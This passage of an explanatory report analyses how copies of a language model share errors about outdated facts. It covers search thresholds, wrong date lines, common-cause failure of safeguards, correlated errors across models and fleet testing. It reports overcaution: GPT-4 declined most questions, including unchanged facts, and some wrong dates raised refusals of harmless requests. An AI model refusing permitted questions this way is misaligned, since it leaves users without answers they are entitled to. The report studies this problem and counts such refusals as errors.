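For the minister's name, p is 31%. A search costs about one cent, so it pays if a wrong name would cost more than about three cents, which covers almost any serious use. For a fact with a one in 10,000 chance of having changed, a wrong answer would have to cost more than $100. (This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which *Chronofy* (2026) also draws on in judging whether stored facts are still valid.)

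Zhang and Choi tried a fixed rule of searching when a fact was at least 50% likely to have changed. With this rule, the system searched on 46% of questions and got 20.5% right, slightly better than the 19.6% from searching every time. But a 50% threshold makes sense only if a mistake is no more than twice as bad as a search. For a four-year office, the system wouldn't check who holds it until about 33 months after its latest evidence.

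Real checks can also do harm. Suppose one corrects 90% of outdated answers but spoils 5% of answers that were still right, perhaps because it finds an old page. Checking then pays when

[0.9p − 0.05(1 − p)] × E > C

The part in brackets is negative when p is below about 5%. For those facts, checking would make the answers worse on average even if it required no resources.

If a million copies need the same minister's name, the operator can check once and give all of them the result. That check costs one cent and covers a million answers, so it's worth checking even facts that rarely change. But an error in the check also reaches every copy.

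### Why calibration doesn't make copies independent

Suppose a million copies give the same minister's name, each with 69% confidence. The minister either is still in office or isn't, so the number of wrong copies is either zero or a million, with an expected value of 310,000. In the earlier formula, the correlation is one and the standard deviation is about 462,000, compared with 462 if the errors were independent.

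The copies can still be perfectly calibrated. Across 100 offices like this one, about 69 of the remembered names would be right. But everyone who asks about one of the other 31 gets the wrong name. Damani and colleagues point out in a footnote that once a model has given an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the model's limited information or computation.

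Zhang and Choi's adjustment lowered the system's confidence in its wrong answers without correcting them. It halved the calibration error of the system that answered from memory, but that system got 17.4% of the questions right both before and after.

Guessing could make the copies disagree. Each could give the remembered name 69% of the time and guess a successor otherwise. Its chance of being right would then fall from 69% to at most 57%, even if it guessed the right successor whenever there was one. The copies' errors would be less correlated but more frequent.

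Using different models is a more promising way to get different errors. Turtel and colleagues suggest combining forecasters trained with different rewards instead of only copies of the best one, though they haven't tested this. Combining models wouldn't help with an event, such as a resignation, that happened after every model's training cutoff.

Doubt therefore helps only if it changes what a copy does. The copy can search, say that it can't confirm the name, or choose an action that works either way, such as addressing a letter to "the Minister of Health" instead of a named person. If a helper passes the name to the main agent without the 69%, the training hasn't helped with that task.

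### When every copy has the same doubts

All copies learn the same estimate of how quickly facts change, and it may be wrong. If a model assumes that ministers serve four years on average, but in some country they serve only one, every copy will be 69% sure that a minister named in 18-month-old data is still in office, when it should be 22% sure. An overall calibration test could miss this error if the model is too cautious about other facts.

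A single default can cause the same problem. *Springdrift* (2026), a system that gives AI agents a lasting memory, halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days unless someone changes the setting. This rate is much too fast for a country's capital city but much too slow for a share price. The right rate can also change over time. Zhang and Choi note that the record for the world's tallest building has changed more often as technology has advanced, so a rate learned from older records would be too low.

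Using a threshold to decide when to check creates another shared failure. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a check, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a change exceeds 10%. For the four-year office, that happens about five months after the latest evidence. Every copy has the same evidence, so if they have the correct date, they all start checking on the same day. If the minister resigned in the second month, every copy would give the old name for the next three months without checking. Once the copies started checking, a service that receives a million questions a day about such offices would suddenly have to pay $10,000 a day for searches.

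Coarse time estimates make a model's confidence change more abruptly. One version of Zhang and Choi's system predicted a single duration and cut confidence to zero as soon as that time had passed. The version that spread its prediction over many possible durations lowered confidence gradually and was better calibrated. Dhingra and colleagues' labels contain only the year, so a model that relied on them would suddenly become more doubtful on January 1.

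Operators can reduce this problem by having a small random share of copies search early. If one in 1,000 copies did this across a million questions, the searches would cost about $10. A single copy that found the new minister could alert the operator, as a user's report could.

Training can also produce too much doubt. When Zhang and Choi put their questions to GPT-4, it declined to answer 86% of them, including 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. Users would learn almost nothing from a refusal, because it would raise the chance that a fact had changed only from 49% to 53%.

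The reward formula can also make a model too uncertain. Some of the formulas that Tan, Lin and colleagues tested penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained with them tended to be less confident. Every copy of an underconfident model would refuse or search too often, and users might start ignoring its warnings.

A poor test can hide excessive doubt. A model that answered "Unknown" to every question would get a perfect score on the questions about 2050, and GPT-4's 95% would look excellent on a test of only changed facts. Developers should include many unchanged facts and count each needless refusal as an error.

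## Whether the remedies fail together

How uncertain a model is about a fact depends on how old its evidence seems, and the model calculates that age from the date in its prompt. A wrong date can therefore make the model less uncertain and less likely to search.

### Following one wrong date

In June 2026 a user asked the agent in the coding program Cursor for today's date, and it answered June 14, 2025. The bug report, *Incorrect year in agent system context (user_info)* (2026), attributes the error to the date line that Cursor adds to the prompt, which reportedly read "Sunday Jun 14, 2025". In *Today is the Wrong Year* (2026), a February report of a similar fault, the user's computer had the right year. The cause is uncertain, because a reply on Cursor's forum described the problem as "quite baked into the model itself" and said that changes to the system prompt had produced mixed results.

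Neither report examines how the error affects searching, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose a user asks on June 14, 2026 who a country's health minister is. The model's latest evidence dates from mid-January 2025, ministers serve four years on average, and a mistake is ten times as bad as a search. By the earlier formulas, the model should search once the chance of a new minister exceeds 10%.

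| Step | Correct date | Date one year early |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age of the evidence | 17 months | 5 months |
| Chance of a new minister | 30% | 9.9% |
| Decision to search | Yes | No |
| Query, if a rule forces a search | "health minister June 2026" | "health minister June 2025" |
| A term listed as ending March 1, 2026 | Over | Still running |

With the wrong date, the model gives the old name from memory and is about 90% confident in it. If it also mentions its cutoff, it will probably describe its information as five months old, which makes the answer look safer than it is.

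A rule that forces a search helps only if the query finds newer pages. Some search tools let the model set a latest publication date, and a limit of June 14, 2025 would exclude every page about a minister appointed since. The model can also write a bad query without a wrong date line. In *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025), another Cursor user reported that the agent assumed it was 2024 when it had no date, and wrote outdated search queries.

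Even a good page may not correct the answer. The large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested applied stated expiry dates almost perfectly. A model that does this equally well but has the wrong date for today would conclude that the old minister's term was still running.

A date one year late does less damage here than an early date, which can prevent the search that would have exposed the error. With the late date, the evidence would look 29 months old and the chance of a new minister would be 45%, so the model would search, though perhaps for pages from 2027. A stated cutoff that is too late can also prevent the search, because the model compares the cutoff with the current date.

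Some remedies don't depend on the date line. A re-ranker that compares each document with the newest one in the collection works the same way whatever date the prompt gives for today, although it can only rank the documents the query found. A notice in the standing instructions that names the new minister should also help.

No experiment described so far tested this whole chain, and real models may not follow every step. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a year in the prompt easily changed the year a model stated but hardly changed the year its verb tenses implied, so a wrong date might affect some steps and not others.

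### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two safeguards each fail 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If a wrong date can disable both, they fail together in more than 0.25% of cases.

Reliability engineers have a simple method for such cases, the *beta-factor model*. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The model splits each device's failures into two parts. A share β comes from a cause that disables all the devices at once, and the rest are independent. If each device fails with probability p, then

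Chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from the shared cause, the first term is 0.2 × 5% = 1% and the second is 4% × 4% = 0.16%. Both safeguards therefore fail together in about 1.2% of cases, more than four times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If one has failed, the chance that the other has too is 23% instead of 5%.

Adding safeguards with the same weakness achieves little:

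| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.006% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.0003% |

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same model to AI systems that review other AI systems. Adding reviewers quickly reduces the chance that they all miss a fault independently, but it doesn't change the chance that they all miss it for a shared reason.

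Reducing what the safeguards share is more useful than adding more of them. If only a tenth of the failures were shared, two safeguards that each failed 5% of the time would fail together in 0.7% of cases, a lower rate than for four safeguards with a fifth of their failures shared.

In the model, the shared cause always disables every safeguard, which may be too pessimistic for dates. Suppose the date is wrong in 1% of sessions, and each of two safeguards fails 50% of the time when the date is wrong and 4.5% of the time when it is right, independently of the other in both cases. Each safeguard still fails in about 5% of sessions overall, but both fail in only 0.45%.

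It also assumes that the safeguards have similar failure rates. Rausand and Lundteigen suggest using the geometric mean as a typical rate when they differ, but warn that the result may be unrealistic if the rates are far apart. The failure rates of a clock and a language model's judgement could easily be that far apart.

A third difficulty is that some definitions of common-cause failure exclude cascades, in which one failure causes the next. The wrong date in the example is partly a cascade, since it leads to a bad query, which leads to an old page. An operator who knows the cause can model it directly, as in the 0.45% calculation, and keep β for unidentified causes.

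The value of one fifth is only an illustration. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values from 0.5% to 10% depending on the type of equipment. Two remedies that read the same date line may well share more of their failures than two pressure sensors do, but nobody seems to have measured β for such remedies.

The timing of the failures also matters. A wrong date in 1% of sessions could mean that a few servers are always wrong, or that every server is wrong during the same 88 hours or so each year. In the second case, every copy loses both safeguards at once.

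### Whether different models make different mistakes

Running different models might reduce what the safeguards share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
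|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. But accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed. An operator who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get models whose errors overlap more than expected.

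Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to choose certain answer positions. GPT-4.1 still gave the same wrong answers as each of three Claude models more often than expected. The excess was statistically significant for two of the three, but the comparison covered only 46 questions.

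Shared errors can make voting worse than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got 84.3% right, and the best single model got 90.5%. The best model is easy to identify after seeing the scores. The vote also gave weak models as much weight as strong ones, so a better-chosen panel might have done better.

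Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Even so, an operator should count joint failures directly as well as calculating them from pairs.

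Forecasting errors seem even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no knowledge.

Some results are more encouraging. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), four models translated texts from Pali, an ancient Indian language. In 132 of the 150 passages with a major error, only one model made one. The study judged only translations that differed unusually far from the references, so it could have missed errors in the others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three programs written by AI agents cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment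 it cites, combining models helped less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

None of these studies of shared errors set out to test dates or outdated facts, but one of Manrique and colleagues' questions comes close. It was about a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, and 14 of the 15 models got it wrong. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the training data. That may not be the whole explanation, because the test included Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, has a listed cutoff of January 2025.

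The date experiments suggest that whether the remedies fail together depends on the type of mistake. Another model is a good check on random-looking changes caused by the date line. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made 108 comparisons between pairs of models over the dates of 2024, and the correlations in accuracy ranged only from −0.17 to 0.25. Even models from the same family, which share a template, did not do well and badly on the same dates.

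Outdated facts are different, because models from many companies learned the same old answer. In Phan and Nguyen's test, seven small models each gave Vietnam's old provinces most of the time. Models still vary somewhat. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B relied more on outdated answers than GPT-4o mini, a model from about the same time. The most useful second model for recent facts is one with a later effective cutoff for the subject, whoever made it.

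A second model offers little protection if the software gives both models the same wrong date or the same outdated page. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that vote on whether to take an action. Different models that read one corrupted index can all vote the same way for the same bad reason.

### Testing a whole fleet

In a test of 1,000 different questions, two independent safeguards with the failure rates above would fail together on two or three, while two that share a fifth of their failures would fail together on about 12. But if the shared cause is a broken clock, a test run on a day when the clock works won't find those extra failures. Operators therefore have to cause the faults deliberately.

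The questions should cover facts that changed recently, facts that could have changed but didn't, and problems unrelated to time. For facts that changed, the operator needs a record of each old answer and when it was true. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such records to separate outdated answers from invented ones. Copies are probably less likely to share an invented answer than an outdated one.

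The first test changes only the date. It should cover every day the model is expected to be in service, including those around New Year, plus a few dates that a broken clock or old template might supply. The operator should record individual answers as well as the average, and use the same prompts as the real service. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step, its accuracy varied more with the date, so a test of short answers could miss part of the effect.

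This test also needs repeat runs on one date. Zahran and colleagues found that changing how many questions the computer processed at once switched 4.2% of answers between right and wrong, about as many as moving the date by a day. Without repeats under identical settings, an operator could mistake one effect for the other. None of the 11 widely used evaluation tools the researchers checked fixed the date by default, so the operator has to set and record it.

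Refusals need to be counted separately from factual errors, because a clock that gives the wrong date could make a service refuse more harmless requests without making its factual answers look much worse. Zahran and colleagues tested six models on 100 harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. No date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed any model's refusal rate, but some dates outside that range raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 6% to 18–22% and Mistral's from 12% to 24%.

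The second test disables search. In one version the search tool is missing, in another it returns an error, and in a third it returns an empty list. In each version, the model should tell the user that it couldn't check. If the copies keep giving confident answers in any version, their answers would also hide a real outage from users.

In the third test, the operator supplies a date one year early and leaves everything else working. The log should show whether the model searched, which year it put in the query, which pages it read, and what it answered. If it found a 2026 page and still gave the old answer, a better search engine won't fix the problem. The same test with a date one year late should show whether the model searches for a year that hasn't started yet.

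The fourth test supplies documents. Ahmed and colleagues recommend checking both whether a current page corrects an outdated model and whether an outdated page misleads a model that was right. Using both checks keeps a model from scoring well by accepting every page, which would pass the first, or by ignoring search, which would pass the second.

The operator should then combine faults. With a correct or wrong date and a current or outdated page, there are four versions of each question. If the outdated page alone spoils 10% of answers, the wrong date alone spoils 10%, and both together spoil 60%, testing them separately would have missed most of the danger. (These numbers are invented.)

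The operator should give each version to several copies, and to another company's model if it plans to use one as a check. Besides accuracy, the results should include the share of copies that got each question wrong and how often two wrong copies gave the same answer. A score of 95% alone doesn't show whether every copy missed the same 5% of questions.

### What variety costs

Operators could make copies less alike, for example by giving them different search indexes. Suppose 10,000 copies use one index, which leads them all to a wrong answer on 2% of questions. The operator then moves half the copies to a second index that has the same error rate but fails independently of the first.

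| | One index | Two indexes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong copies | 200 | 200 |
| Questions with all 10,000 wrong | 2% | 0.04% |
| Questions with 5,000 wrong | 0% | 3.92% |

All the copies fail together 50 times less often, but nearly twice as many questions now get wrong answers from some copies. Two people in the same office could ask about the same tax rule and get different answers. The disagreement is useful if somebody compares the copies' answers, but otherwise it mostly creates confusion.

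The benefit is also smaller if the two indexes share a supplier. If a fifth of their failures were shared, all the copies would be wrong at once on 0.43% of questions, about ten times the figure for independent indexes. And if the second index were wrong on 4% of questions instead of 2%, the average number of wrong copies would rise from 200 to 300.

A varied group of models can do better than a uniform group with higher average accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which models with an average accuracy of 72% combine to answer a question correctly, while a group averaging 81% fails because most of its members make the same mistake. This is only one example, and the benefit depends on combining the answers. A user who gets an answer from one randomly chosen model gets the lower average accuracy and no benefit from the variety.

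For most services, it's probably better to let the best system answer every user and have a different one recheck a small sample of the answers. If 5,000 people ask the same question, rechecking 1% of the answers gives about 50 chances to notice a disagreement, and users still get consistent answers. The second system should have its own search index and its own source for the current date, and preferably a later training cutoff. Some disagreements will be false alarms, so someone has to check them against an official record.

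Using more varied systems makes more sense when all the copies failing at once would be very hard to undo, as with thousands of tax forms filed overnight. Even then, requiring two systems to agree before filing may be safer than letting each file half the forms, because it stops many wrong forms, though it also delays some correct ones.

Staggered updates make the fleet's knowledge older on average. Suppose a new model comes out every six months, four months after its cutoff. If every copy switches immediately, the average age of the fleet's knowledge is seven months. If half the copies always stay one version behind, the average is ten months. If only 5% stay behind, the average is 7.3 months, and there is still an older version for comparison, much as there is for a few days during a staged release.

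Variety also gives the operator more to maintain. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid mixing equipment, partly because the added complexity can lead to human error during maintenance. A team that runs two indexes and three prompt templates could correct a date line in two templates and forget the third. The program that combines the answers can also fail, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that adding agents can't make a voting system more reliable than its vote counter.

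Independent clocks are the easiest kind of variety to justify, because copies serving the same user should normally have the same date. The software can compare several clocks, choose one date and send it to all of that user's copies. Two clocks are enough to reveal a disagreement, and a third can usually settle it. But the clocks need separate time sources, since two servers that copy the time from the same faulty machine will show the same wrong date. A calendar check would also have caught the date line in the Cursor report, since June 14, 2025 was a Saturday.
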